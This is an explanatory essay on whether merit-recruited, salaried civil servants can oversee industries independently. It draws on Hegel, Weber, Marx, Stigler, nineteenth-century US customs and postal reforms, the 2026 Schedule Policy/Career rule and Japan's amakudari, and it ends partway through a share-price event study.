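# Can Merit-Recruited, Salaried Civil Servants Oversee Powerful Companies Independently?

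## What a merit-recruited, salaried civil service is and why it might be independent

Governments oversee large companies mainly through civil servants, such as bank supervisors, aircraft certifiers, drug reviewers and, more recently, the staff of public bodies that test advanced AI models. In the modern form of the civil service, these officials are hired for their ability, live on a public salary and owe nothing to any private interest, including the companies they oversee.

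Officials who are both expert and independent are hard to find. Judging whether a bank's loans are sound, or whether an aircraft's control software is safe, takes someone who understands loans or control software about as well as the company's own staff do. Most people with that knowledge learned it in the industry, and they work there now, used to work there, or could soon take a better-paid job there. A government that rejects everyone with such ties risks hiring officials who cannot follow what the company tells them. If it hires freely from the industry, it gets officials whose friends, habits and future earnings may all be tied to that industry. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and it is always independence from a particular person or group.

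The terms below recur throughout the law and research on the subject. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Merit recruitment | Filling public posts by open competition on proven ability, not by political or personal favour | Anyone may sit the bank examiners' test, and the agency hires from the top of the list |
| Patronage | Filling public posts as a reward for political or personal loyalty | A new mayor gives the harbour inspector's job to a campaign organiser |
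| Salary | Fixed pay from the state that does not vary with an official's decisions | An inspector earns the same whether she passes or fails a ship, which is not true of one who lives on fees |
| Tenure | The right to keep a post for as long as one performs its duties | A minister who dislikes a safety report cannot dismiss the person who wrote it |
| Career civil service | A body of permanent, salaried officials who keep their posts when governments change | The same officials brief the outgoing minister in May and the new one in June |
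| Regulatory capture | The steering of a public body's decisions toward the interests of the industry it oversees and away from the public's | A regulator refuses licences to new airlines so that the old ones can keep fares high |
| Revolving door | Movement of people between a public body and the companies it oversees, in either direction | A securities lawyer leaves the regulator for a firm that defends banks |
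| Cooling-off period | A time after leaving office during which a former official may not take certain jobs or lobby former colleagues | A drug reviewer must wait a year before joining a drug maker |
| Recusal | Standing aside from a decision in which one has a personal interest | An official who owns shares in a company leaves the room when its case comes up |
| Rotation | Moving officials on a schedule so that none oversees the same company for long | A bank's lead examiner moves to a different bank after five years |

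A legislature needs extra precautions such as cooling-off periods, recusal and rotation only if open competition, a salary and tenure fail to keep officials independent by themselves. One of the fullest arguments that these basic features can be enough, given the right training and supervision, is two centuries old.

### Hegel's universal estate

Hegel, in *Philosophy of Right* (1820), divided society into three classes according to their work: farmers, business people and civil servants. He called civil servants the universal class, or universal estate, because their task is to serve the interest of the whole community, while everyone else looks after some part of it. Most of what he wrote about them explains how people with ordinary wants could do this job.

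Hegel began by arguing that officials are necessary because private interests conflict with one another and with matters of common concern. Trades, professions and towns run their own affairs through what he called Corporations, by which he meant self-governing associations, not companies in the modern sense. A Corporation's officers get their authority from their fellow members and manage those members' interests. Hegel thought this was proper within limits. The officers know their own trade but have a much weaker grasp of how it affects wider matters, so executive civil servants must hold them to the law and the general interest.

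A merit-recruited civil service appoints people for their knowledge and proven ability rather than their birth. This assures the state of competent people and gives every citizen a chance to join the service. Hegel pointed out that an examination alone cannot decide whom to appoint. Administration does not require genius, so many candidates will qualify and no test can rank them exactly. In his account, the crown makes the final choice among them, so the merit system includes a political decision from the start.

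Hegel also requires that the official have either private means or a state allowance, so that he need not work elsewhere for a living (section 205). A secure living removes outside pressure that could tempt him to neglect his duties for his own gain (section 294). In return, he gives up the pursuit of his own ends and finds his satisfaction in the work. He keeps the post as long as he does that work. Hegel refused to call this a contract, since an agent performs a single service while an official puts his main interests, intellectual as well as material, into the post. He contrasted the civil servant with two figures he thought useless to a state: the knight errant, who does justice only when he feels like it, and the man who stays in his post purely for the living. The state's power also protects officials from the anger of people whose interests they override.

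Hegel argued that training and the size of the state also help make officials independent. He thought that an education in thought and ethical conduct offsets the mechanical side of office work. He also thought that family ties and personal grudges weigh less in a large state, and that people who spend their days on important public questions get used to thinking in general terms.

Hegel relied on outside checks as well as good character. Superiors control officials through the hierarchy and make them answer for what they do. But superiors cannot watch every dealing between an official and a citizen, and Hegel granted that officials may form a clique with common interests against those above and below them. So the Corporations, which have their own rights, check officials from below. In section 301 he added that officials prepare their work more carefully when they expect public criticism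 from an assembly. Where such checks had failed, he wrote, the administration of justice had become an instrument of profit and tyranny, with the law obscured by pedantry and a foreign language.

If Hegel was right, officials with proven ability and secure pay should reach the same decision whether or not it suits the industry. Where they do not, some part of his scheme should be missing. For example, the pay may have been poor, or a patron may have made the appointment. If officials still favored the companies in a service that had every part of the scheme, that would be strong evidence against him.

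Two parts of Hegel's argument look weak even before any evidence is considered. First, a salary addresses need but hardly touches ambition. It reduces the pressure on a poor official who might accept a bribe, but Hegel did not discuss a comfortable official who is offered several times her pay. Second, the check from below is exercised by the same bodies that the officials supervise. A guild's protest against an arbitrary official is a safeguard, but a modern industry association pressing its regulator takes the same form, and critics expect this to be one of the main ways that regulatory capture happens.

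### Weber's career official

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) described much the same official without the philosophy. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, explain that his account is an ideal type, a deliberately pure model for comparison with real administrations. In Weber's chapter "Bureaucracy", reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, the official has completed prescribed training and passed special examinations, and is appointed by a superior rather than elected. He works full time and keeps public money apart from his own. His salary depends on his rank and perhaps his length of service, he receives a pension in old age, and he expects to rise through a fixed order of posts. He normally holds office for life. Weber explained that the law protects him from dismissal so that he can perform his duties impersonally, and that this protection does not make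 him the owner of the office.

Under older arrangements, a man bought his post, or collected a tax and kept whatever remained after paying his ruler a set sum. The office was his private property, to be run for profit. Weber's official, by contrast, owes his loyalty to the purpose of the office and accepts that duty in exchange for a secure existence.

So far this supports Hegel, but Weber worried much more than Hegel did about whom the official depends on. Other things being equal, he wrote, only officials with property of their own can afford to risk losing their posts, so recruiting people without property increases the power of rulers. A salary protects an official from bribers, but it also makes him dependent on whoever controls his job. Weber also thought a well-ordered administration would work for anybody who gained control of it, so an occupying enemy would need to replace only the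 top officials.

Rulers do not always get their way, because they are amateurs facing experts. Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and by Weber's account his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. But Weber made one exception to the superiority of official knowledge, which is central to the oversight of companies. Business interests know their own field better than the bureaucracy does. A firm that gets its facts wrong loses money and may fail, while an official responsible for an error in official statistics loses nothing directly. Secrets are also safer in a company's books than in a public authority's files. For these reasons, he argued, official measures to steer the economy very often miss their aim, or fail because the people affected know more.

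He also remarked that security and social esteem make public posts attractive, so the state can pay relatively little, especially in countries where people cannot make colonial fortunes. He thought officials had less esteem in new settlements with great economic opportunities, such as the United States. It seems to follow that how well a given salary keeps an official in his post depends on what else he could earn. This bears on the revolving door, and Hegel's account of need leaves it out.

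If Weber's model is right, officials should make regular, rule-bound decisions, but they should tend to lose disputes with companies over facts and disputes with political chiefs who can punish them. An agency that regularly understood a company's business better than the company did would be evidence against the model, as would officials without private means who defied their rulers and suffered nothing for it.

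### Marx's objection

Marx had already criticized Hegel much more harshly in *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right* (1843), which goes through the paragraphs on the civil service one at a time. He first complained that they contain hardly any argument. Most of them, he wrote, could have come word for word from the Prussian legal code, and they describe the bureaucracy partly as it was and partly as its officials liked to see it.

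The main charge is that a class of officials whose job is to serve the general interest will turn it into an interest of their own. The state's purpose becomes the individual official's private purpose, "a pursuit of higher posts, the building of a career." The service becomes a closed society inside the state and guards what it knows, so making anything public looks like betrayal. The hierarchy also fails to produce knowledge of the whole, because those at the top trust their subordinates to understand the details, the subordinates trust the top to understand the general picture, and each side deceives the other.

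Marx then rejected Hegel's safeguards. Open examinations give every citizen the chance to become an official, but every Catholic has the chance to become a priest, and the clergy still confronts the laity as a separate power. Control from above does not protect the public, because the hierarchy is itself the main abuse. Superiors punish an official who offends against it and shield one who does wrong on its behalf. The check from the Corporations is an unresolved conflict. Marx also found it odd to rely on education to make the man inside the civil servant protect the public from the civil servant, since the official depends on his office for a living and its routine will outweigh his education. Nor did he think a large state would help, citing Russia as a counterexample.

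Marx argued that the bureaucracy at first fights the Corporations to make room for itself, then works hard to preserve them because it depends on them. If the same is true of a modern regulator, its officials would have a stake in the survival of the industry they supervise, even without a bribe or job offer.

Roundtree (2021), in *Marx's Democratization of Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, observes that Marx never extended his criticism to Hegel's assumption that officials would know enough about society to regulate it well. Weber did doubt this, at least where business was concerned. He also came close to Marx on the central point, writing that "reasons of state" is a vague ideal and that the bureaucracy's own power interests decide doubtful cases. He thought officials defended few things as fanatically as official secrecy, and that they preferred a poorly informed parliament.

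Marx gave no cases or figures to support his reply, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. It implies that officials will keep information to themselves, defend their agency's jurisdiction and cover for one another even when no company or minister is pressuring them. Finding officials who were promoted after publishing their own agency's failures, or after recommending that it give up powers it no longer needed, would be evidence against it.

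### Stigler's theory of capture

Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Unlike Marx and Weber, he expected the companies themselves to design the rules. The idea has since become known as "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on the article that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

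The reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer entry barriers over cash subsidies, because new firms would enter to share the subsidies. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted one new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. The federal deposit insurer had used its powers to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent.

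A democracy can put up with this because the industry that benefits has more reason to follow the policy than the voters who bear its cost. By Stigler's figure, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more, but the cost was spread so thinly that few voters had reason to study the quotas, while refiners had every reason to. A politician who votes against favours for ten large industries gains ten organised opponents and very few grateful supporters. Political parties need votes and money, and an industry can deliver both. ProMarket (2021), a retrospective on Stigler's article, adds another reward, which is employment after a political career ends.

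Stigler tested the idea on truck weights. In the early 1930s every American state limited how heavy a truck could be. Railways wanted low limits, because trucks were taking their short-haul freight, and farmers with trucks wanted high ones. He fitted the equation

weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of roads with a good surface)

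across the states. All three factors worked in the direction he expected. Limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where long rail hauls left the railways less exposed to competition, and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks the equation accounted for about half of the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks it accounted for about a quarter, and there the effect of road quality was too imprecise to distinguish from chance, although Stigler described all three factors as significant. His second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, came out weaker, and he said himself that the results were "not robust".

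This evidence concerns the content of rules and shows, fairly well for trucks, that regulation tracked the economic interests of organised groups. It does not isolate how salaried officials apply those rules, or whether officials with different backgrounds would apply them differently. It also suggests that regulation does not simply favour the most powerful company. When the government allocated oil quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest received 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

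Later readers have qualified the claim. One essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses, with its most famous line as the main example. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that regulation is sometimes worse than the problem it addresses but denies that it always is. The economist Sam Peltzman's restatement, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is also less absolute. Peltzman observes that rules with real safety benefits can still favour large firms. Proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, which big companies can bear more easily than small ones, and the compliance costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market. The fact that a rule helps established firms is therefore weak evidence that they secured it.

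A tough decision against an industry is weak evidence against Stigler's theory, which can explain burdensome regulation as an exception, for instance when a rival group has more political strength. A fairer test compares public bodies that face similar industry pressure but have different rules on hiring, pay or later employment, or follows one body through a change in those rules. If decisions change with the rules, then staffing affects decisions in a way that Stigler's theory mostly ignores. If decisions still follow the industry's political strength, then Stigler was right and civil service reform will not make oversight more independent.

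He did see a way to get a different kind of regulator. He wrote that economists achieved nothing by criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission, the regulator of railways and trucking, for favouring the railways. Changing the commission would require changing its political support and rewarding commissioners on some basis "unrelated to their services to the carriers." The second condition is very nearly Hegel's case for a salary. The two men disagree over whether politicians, who depend on the same industries, will ever set up such rewards and leave them alone.

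### Three threats to independence

These arguments point to three sources of pressure on an official, who can resist one while giving way to another. The industry she oversees can influence her through the prospect of a job, long acquaintance, or its greater knowledge. Her political superiors control appointments and budgets, and sometimes dismissal. Her own service can reward her for protecting its reputation and jurisdiction, even when no company or minister has asked for anything.

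An official can come under pressure from the industry, her political superiors or the service itself, and protection against one often weakens the defence against another. Tenure makes it harder for a minister to punish an official for an honest finding, but also harder to break up a self-serving clique of officials. Closer control by elected politicians restrains the clique, but makes it easier for an industry with allies in the legislature to influence officials. A ban on hiring from the industry removes one source of loyalty to it, but may leave the agency dependent on the company's own account of the facts. A single verdict of "independent" or "captured" on an oversight body is therefore less useful than asking, for each of the three, what it could do to an official who displeased it and whether her decisions changed when that power did.

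## US customs and post offices: from fees and patronage to salaries and examinations

In the mid-nineteenth century, American officials usually owed their jobs to a political party, and many lived partly on fees and fines they collected. Lawmakers moved them onto salaries over several decades, and in 1883 Congress introduced examinations for about a tenth of federal jobs. Large offices came under the new rules before small ones, so economists can compare the two and estimate what the rules changed.

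### How customs officers earned their living

Customs officers assessed duties on imports, which brought in more than half of federal revenue by the early 1880s. Merchants could save a great deal by understating the value of a shipment. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez 2021) describes how officers checked the merchant's list of goods and calculated the duty. Wheat only had to be weighed, but for goods taxed by value, an appraiser had to know prices in the exporting country well enough to spot a false invoice. Some goods also fit several categories with different duties. Pickle forks, for example, could plausibly go into three. An officer who knew little about the trade had to take the importer's word for much of what he was supposed to check.

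Party bosses gave these posts to supporters and often took a cut of their salaries, known as a political assessment. The Jay Commission, which investigated the port of New York in 1877, reported that some clerks had no duties and that the law against taking bribes was not enforced. Some employees copied the weights that foreign shippers had marked on the packages. In Philadelphia, another commission found officers accepting gifts of wine from steamship lines. Estimates of the share of revenue that New York lost through fraud and error ranged from 25 percent to the city's Chamber of Commerce figure of 40 percent. These estimates are rough because such losses are hard to measure.

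The way customs officers were paid gave them other motives. In *Donovan v. United States*, a Supreme Court case from the 1870s, Justice Clifford wrote that they lived mainly on fees, commissions and allowances. The collector in charge of a port also received a sum called a salary, but it was much smaller than his total pay. Since 1789, the law had also given collectors a share of fines, penalties and forfeited goods.

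In *The Banishment of the Profit Motive from American Government*, the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo (2014) distinguishes two kinds of payment to officials. Facilitative payments are for a service that people want, such as a land title, and bounties are for something they resist, such as a prosecution. An official who lives on facilitative payments sees the public as customers and reads the law in their favor, while one who lives on bounties, such as a share of each fine, earns more by finding more offenders.

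Early customs collectors were also close to the merchants because of how they were chosen. Parrillo cites the historian Gautham Rao, who showed that the government deliberately picked them from each port's family and business networks, and that they bent federal law to suit their neighbors. This worked while tariffs were modest. When Congress raised tariffs around mid-century, it relied more on moieties, the officers' shares of penalties. A review of Parrillo's book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, describes officers hunting for every possible infraction while merchants, who had earlier complied willingly if loosely, turned to evasion. According to Moreira and Pérez, Parrillo found that a change in these rewards in the 1860s raised revenue from fines nearly sevenfold.

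The moiety system, which paid customs officers a share of fines and forfeitures, shows that officials can be biased against an industry as well as toward it. It gave officers a strong reason to resist a merchant's friendship and an equally strong one to find him guilty. Congress repealed the customs moieties in 1874, nine years before it introduced examinations.

### Why salaries replaced fees and bounties

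Parrillo tested Weber's explanation of salaries against this history and found a poor fit. In Weber's model, a salary comes with a lifelong career and control from above. American officials often received salaries decades before the other two, and some never got the other two at all. District attorneys, for example, moved to salaries but still had to win an election every few years.

Parrillo's own explanation starts from how officials treated the public. He reports that clerks who earned a fee for each new citizen naturalised people much faster and more willingly than their salaried successors did. Land officers who earned fees from settlers also gave out homesteads freely. Around 1900, nativists, who wanted less immigration, and conservationists, who wanted to protect public land, became organised enough to object. They helped to replace the fee earners with salaried officials, who lost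 no income when they refused an applicant.

This is some of the clearest evidence in his history that how officials are paid affects their decisions, though it does not isolate the effect of pay. The groups that campaigned for salaries also wanted stricter decisions, and the new officials may well have been stricter for other reasons.

Bounties, by contrast, produced plenty of enforcement but failed because people went on resisting the laws, perhaps more than before. Lawmakers concluded that the public would cooperate more readily with officials who seemed to have nothing to gain. Ariens (2014), reviewing the book *Against the Profit Motive*, adds that bounty hunters applied the law mercilessly and sometimes fraudulently.

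Business interests could also favor a salary. The Cato Institute review describes how police in Birmingham, Alabama, earned money for each arrest and so arrested many Black workers for offences such as gambling. Workers left for places where the police were less likely to harass them, employers complained, and the arrest payments ended. The reviewer also doubts that a salary makes anyone disinterested, because a salaried prosecutor can still pursue famous cases to help him win higher office. Hegel's case for a salary also left out such ambition.

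A salaried customs clerk in 1880 no longer had much financial interest in individual cases, but he still depended on politicians because he could lose his job when another party won the presidency.

### The Pendleton Act of 1883

The Pendleton Act began to change this. A disappointed office-seeker shot President James Garfield in July 1881, which gave reformers a powerful example. After the Democrats won the House of Representatives in 1882, Republicans also had a partisan reason to support the bill. They expected to lose the presidency and hoped the bill would protect Republican officeholders from dismissal. Stigler doubted that politicians would ever set up an independent service, but these politicians did, partly because they expected their opponents to control it next.

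The act required managers to fill certain "classified" posts from the four highest scorers in an open examination, or the three highest from 1888. A bipartisan Civil Service Commission supervised the examinations, local boards marked them without knowing the candidates' names, and no question could be about anyone's politics. The customs service's nine examinations tested practical skills. Would-be clerks did bookkeeping, and would-be gaugers took measurements. The act also banned political assessments for all federal employees, classified or not.

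At first the act covered departmental staff in Washington and the larger customs and post offices. A customs district came under the act if it had at least 50 employees, and the examinations there applied only to jobs paying $900 a year or more. Eleven districts qualified, including New York, Boston and San Francisco. Post offices in 23 large cities qualified under a similar threshold of 50 employees. Government Executive (2022) cites the historian Richard White's figures that the act initially covered 14,000 of 133,000 federal employees and that patronage jobs grew from 118,000 in 1883 to 150,000 in 1901. The president could extend coverage by executive order, and by 1921 it had reached 80 percent of the civilian workforce.

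Scholars disagree about whether the act gave anyone tenure. Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, write that it protected classified employees from dismissal without cause. Moreira and Pérez write that it protected them only from dismissal for refusing to pay assessments or do political work. They quote the Civil Service Commission's 1883 statement that the power to remove people for partisan reasons "remains unchanged", and they date a general requirement of just cause to the Lloyd-La Follette Act of 1912. Their reading seems safer because it relies on what the commission wrote at the time.

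### Examinations in the customs districts

Moreira and Pérez compared districts that had to use examinations with smaller ones that did not, before and after 1883. They used this equation:

outcome = district effect + year effect + β × (covered district, after 1883) + other factors + error

The district effect removes lasting differences between, say, New York and a small port, and the year effect removes changes that affected every district. β is then how much more the outcome changed in the covered districts than in the others. If turnover fell by 20 points in covered districts and by 7 points elsewhere, β would be −13 points.

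This comparison isolates the effect of examinations fairly well. If the act gave no tenure and the ban on assessments applied everywhere, examinations were the main difference between the two groups. The method also assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Moreira and Pérez checked that the groups had followed the same trend before 1883, that no district had cut its staff to stay below 50, and that invented thresholds produced no effects. Their personnel records covered about 50,000 employee-years from 1871 to 1893, and they matched names to the census to learn what employees had done before joining.

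The examinations changed who got the jobs. Before the reform, fewer than 10 percent of recruits had had a professional occupation. New employees in examined posts were 9 percentage points more likely to have had one, and 11 points less likely to have come from unskilled work. Turnover over two years, which averaged 47 percent in the other districts, fell by 12.6 points. Almost all of that fall came when the presidency changed party. Managers could still dismiss people, but they had less reason to do so once they could no longer give the vacancy to a friend.

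The districts showed no statistically significant change in spending, revenue, or revenue per dollar spent. The estimates are imprecise, however. They rule out a cut in spending of more than 17 percent and a rise in revenue of more than 21 percent, but not a moderate improvement. Moreira and Pérez found that total expenses were 8 percent higher in 1897 than in 1883, although the Civil Service Commission had reported that the cost of collection fell by about a quarter.

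Managers had also got around the rules by creating more jobs that paid less than $900, which needed no examination. The share of employees in exempt posts rose by 18 percentage points in the covered districts, and by 26 points among new recruits, from below 15 percent. The number of exempt workers grew by 62 percent, while the number in examined posts seems to have fallen by about a fifth, although that estimate is less certain. At Burlington, Vermont, the number of examined posts fell from 21 to 3 under one head of the office, who could lower salaries or change job titles. Congress set the overall budget, so money saved on examined staff could pay for more low-paid patronage jobs.

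The examinations did not cover the collectors who ran each district either. The president still nominated them, and they still appointed and removed staff. To find out whether collectors mattered, Moreira and Pérez looked at 33 who died in office, since a death is unlikely to be a response to poor results. Spending varied 76 percent more around these deaths than it normally did. The evidence for revenue was weaker, but the spending result suggests that a district with well-chosen clerks could still depend heavily on a political appointee.

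None of this directly measures whether officers became firmer with importers. Less bribery should have meant more revenue, but revenue did not clearly rise. The closest measure, which combined fines with charges for storage and labor, showed no significant change. The customs study is therefore good evidence about qualifications and political turnover, but it does not show whether examinations made officers harder for importers to influence.

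### Stable jobs in the post offices

Aneja and Xu found a more favorable result for post offices. They counted delivery errors in 2,319 cities between 1879 and 1901. Clerks of the Railway Mail Service, a separate branch, recorded the errors, so a local office could not improve its figures by hiding mistakes. The act covered 23 cities in 1883, and a presidential order added 556 more in 1893. Aneja and Xu compared the cities in each wave with cities not yet under the rules, and adjusted for office size because larger offices joined earlier.

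Errors fell by 15 to 20 percent after a city joined. Each carrier handled 8 to 10 percent more mail, and the cost of handling an item fell by 10 to 12 percent. Errors fell after both the 1883 and 1893 waves, so some other event in either year is unlikely to explain the drop.

This design measures the combined effect of the reforms, so Aneja and Xu ran further tests to find out what the examinations contributed. They found no clear change in who was hired, judging by crude measures such as age, literacy and birthplace. Five years after the rules took effect, about half the staff of the average covered office were still patronage hires. Those employees also became less likely to leave, even though they had never sat an examination. The yearly departure rate, which averaged 18 percent, fell by about 5 percentage points. Departures and errors both fell most in presidential election years. Xu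 told the American Economic Association in *Building better bureaucracy* (2024) that lower turnover, rather than selection by merit, seemed to explain the improvement.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Aneja and Xu point out that their estimate lies within the range that Moreira and Pérez could not rule out, and customs had only eleven covered districts. The post office rules also covered every clerk and carrier, so postmasters, unlike customs managers, could not create exempt jobs below a salary line. Examinations reduced the turnover that came with elections in both services, and in the post offices the work improved as well.

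However, sorting letters differs from judging a company, because a postal clerk rarely faces a rich firm that wants him to make a particular mistake. The results show that a stable staff does routine work better and that hiring rules can weaken a party's control of it. They provide little evidence about officials whose decisions could cost an industry millions.

### Comparisons between countries

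Studies of corruption across countries address that question more directly, but their evidence is weaker. Nearly all build on the work of sociologist Peter Evans and economist James Rauch, who surveyed the civil services of 35 developing countries. In 2000 they reported that merit recruitment was most clearly linked to better performance, including on corruption. Internal promotion and stable careers came next, but Evans and Rauch could not establish a clear effect of competitive salaries. In 2012 political scientists Carl Dahlström, Victor Lapuente and Jan Teorell examined 52 countries. They found that merit recruitment was associated with less corruption even after they controlled for many other explanations, while competitive pay, job security and internal promotion showed no significant link.

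These results count against the idea that a good salary alone keeps officials honest. They also differ from those of the post office study, where stability seemed to matter more than selection. The studies measured different things, and an official skilled enough to avoid mistakes may still take bribes.

Correlation cannot show whether merit recruitment reduces corruption, because countries with honest politicians may be more willing to hire on merit. Wealth, courts and a free press could also encourage both. Aneja and Xu note that governments usually reform a whole administration at once, which leaves no similar group for comparison. Laws requiring merit recruitment are also a poor guide to practice. Moreira and Pérez cite Christian Schuster's finding that 94 of 117 countries had such laws by 2015, but that having one had little to do with whether survey respondents described hiring as meritocratic.

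An earlier study by Xu, which Moreira and Pérez summarise, avoids some of these problems by looking at a single service. Governors of British colonies performed worse when they were socially connected to the minister who appointed them. The difference disappeared after a reform put appointments under a supervisory board to limit patronage. The reform introduced no examination, so restricting a patron's discretion can help even without one.

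### Schedule Policy/Career

The United States is now reducing the protection that Congress built up after 1883. Federal employees in the Schedule Policy/Career category remain career employees but lose most of their protection against dismissal. President Trump ordered an earlier version, Schedule F, in 2020 and revived it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel rules, issued the final rule in February 2026. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026), the rule could eventually affect about 50,000 jobs, or 2 percent of the federal workforce.

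An executive order of 3 June 2026 moved the first group, close to 8,000 employees. Agencies can now dismiss them in one step, without advance notice or a formal period in which to improve, according to the Federal News Network's *OPM details changes for federal employees in Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). It is hard to tell how many of them oversee companies. In July, Wagner (2026) reported in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* that the administration had published very little about which jobs it had moved. By August, agencies were advertising further posts under the new category, according to Wagner's *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (2026).

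OPM (2026) justifies the rule as a way to strengthen employee accountability and "democratic responsiveness" and to solve long-standing problems in managing poor performance. On this view, officials who shape policy should not be able to obstruct what voters chose when they elected a president. OPM still tells managers in its guidance to be fair and to base dismissals on performance, conduct or reasons related to the job or mission. A senior official told reporters that people who do their jobs competently "have nothing to be afraid of."

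Critics answer that a manager can describe almost any political dismissal as a performance matter. In the Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026), Skye Perryman of the legal group Democracy Forward argues that the rule makes politically motivated hiring and firing easier. The National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026) reports that employees in the new category cannot challenge a dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board, an appeals body for federal staff. They also cannot take a complaint of retaliation for whistleblowing to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such cases. Their own agency hears the complaint instead, and a political appointee may decide it. OPM (2026) replies that retaliation remains illegal and that it has given agencies a model policy against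 it.

The nineteenth-century evidence gives the government some support. Aneja and Xu studied clerks and carriers, and they expect the benefits of political insulation to vary with an official's seniority and with how much the job depends on party policy. Employees could still lose their jobs under the Pendleton Act, but turnover fell because managers had to replace them through open competition. This suggests that easier dismissal is most likely to revive patronage where political superiors can also choose the successor.

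In 2025 OPM told agencies to ask applicants for nonpartisan jobs to write about how they would advance the president's policies. More than 70,000 job postings had included the question when a federal judge in Boston blocked it in September 2026 (Anews, *US judge blocks Trump administrations loyalty question for job applicants*, 2026). He found that employees had reasonably taken it as an attempt to learn applicants' political views. OPM had defended the question as optional.

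By early December 2026, the courts had not settled whether Schedule Policy/Career is lawful. Judges in Washington and Maryland had paused earlier suits until the final rule appeared, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Rule Over Federal Worker Firings Exhumes Lawsuits* (2026). Challengers then returned to court. In Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June, they argue that the orders and the rule remove protections that Congress required.

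The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* describes a procedural obstacle to legal challenges. The president places jobs in the category himself, and the law governing how agencies make rules does not treat him as an agency. Challenges may therefore depend on how OPM and other agencies carry out his orders. A wider dispute concerns dismissals that the administration bases directly on Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers. On 4 December, Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* that one such case could go ahead.

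## Japan: a merit-based elite that retires into the industries it oversees

Japan's central ministries have long had the kind of civil service that the Pendleton Act's supporters wanted for the United States. They hire through hard examinations, and their officials usually stay for a whole career, whichever party governs. Many then retire to jobs at companies and associations that their ministry regulates or funds, a practice known as amakudari ("descent from heaven").

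### How amakudari works

An official's prospects depend on which examination he passed. "Career" officials passed the most demanding examination and compete for the top posts, while "noncareer" officials passed a lower-level one. The Ministry of Finance and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) have the most prestige and recruit heavily from the University of Tokyo. Officials who join a ministry in the same year form a cohort and rise through the early grades at about the same pace.

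There are fewer posts at each rank, from section chief to bureau chief to vice-minister, the highest a career official can reach. Those who miss a promotion resign, and the rest have usually retired at about 60, before they could draw a pension. Pay was also modest. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) cites an estimate that civil servants earned 11 percent less than the average national wage in 1989, although many had degrees from elite universities. Hegel expected a secure living to keep officials honest, and Weber's model official received a pension in old age, but Japanese officials had security only until they retired.

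The ministries made up for this by finding their retirees new jobs. Of 538 senior officials who retired in the year to August 2000, 485 had a new post within three months. Some took several such posts in a row, and the Japanese call them "migratory birds".

Incerti argues that ministries find jobs for retiring officials partly for their own benefit. Nobody can tell which recruits will reach the top, so a ministry that pays less than private employers has to offer all of them a good second career. Former officials also give the ministry informal influence over the organisations they join. This resembles Marx's prediction that officials would form an interest of their own. Because ministries rely on these jobs, an official who antagonises an industry may spoil his colleagues' prospects as well as his own.

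### What firms, officials and ministries gain

Since 2008, Japanese law has required officials to report the jobs they take after leaving, and Incerti used these reports to trace the first job of every official who moved between 2009 and 2019. For-profit companies hired 6,126 of them, while nonprofits and public corporations hired 6,314. Among vice-ministers and assistant vice-ministers, 51 percent joined companies listed on the stock exchange, compared with 31 percent of lower-ranking officials. Another 48 percent of the lower-ranking officials joined "public interest corporations", nonprofits often funded largely by the government.

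Many officials took jobs in the industries their ministries oversaw. Construction and transport companies hired mainly from the infrastructure ministry, and banks hired mainly from the Ministry of Finance, which sent 28 officials to private banks and 115 to regional credit unions. The reports do not give salaries, so the study does not show how much these jobs paid.

To see whether companies gained government loans by hiring former officials, Incerti matched each hiring company with companies of similar size and finances that had not hired one. He then compared how their loans changed after the hire. Relative to their matches, hiring companies held about 3 billion yen more in government loans two and three years after the hire, and the difference disappeared by the fifth year. Only hires from METI and the Ministry of Finance had a detectable effect.

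A company in trouble might hire an official and apply for a loan at the same time, without one causing the other. Companies that hired officials did earn less than half the return on investment of those that did not. Incerti found no significant difference in how the matched companies' loans were changing before the hire. When he required companies to match for two years before the hire instead of one, the overall result became too imprecise to distinguish from chance, but the increase in the year of the hire remained significant for METI and Ministry of Finance hires. The evidence that hiring from those two ministries brings a benefit is therefore fairly good, but the evidence on how long it lasts is weaker.

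Investors also seemed to value some of these hires. Incerti found 47 newspaper announcements of a listed company hiring a vice-minister or assistant vice-minister, and measured how the share price moved that day relative to the market:

abnormal return = company's return − (a + b × return on the Nikkei 225 share index)

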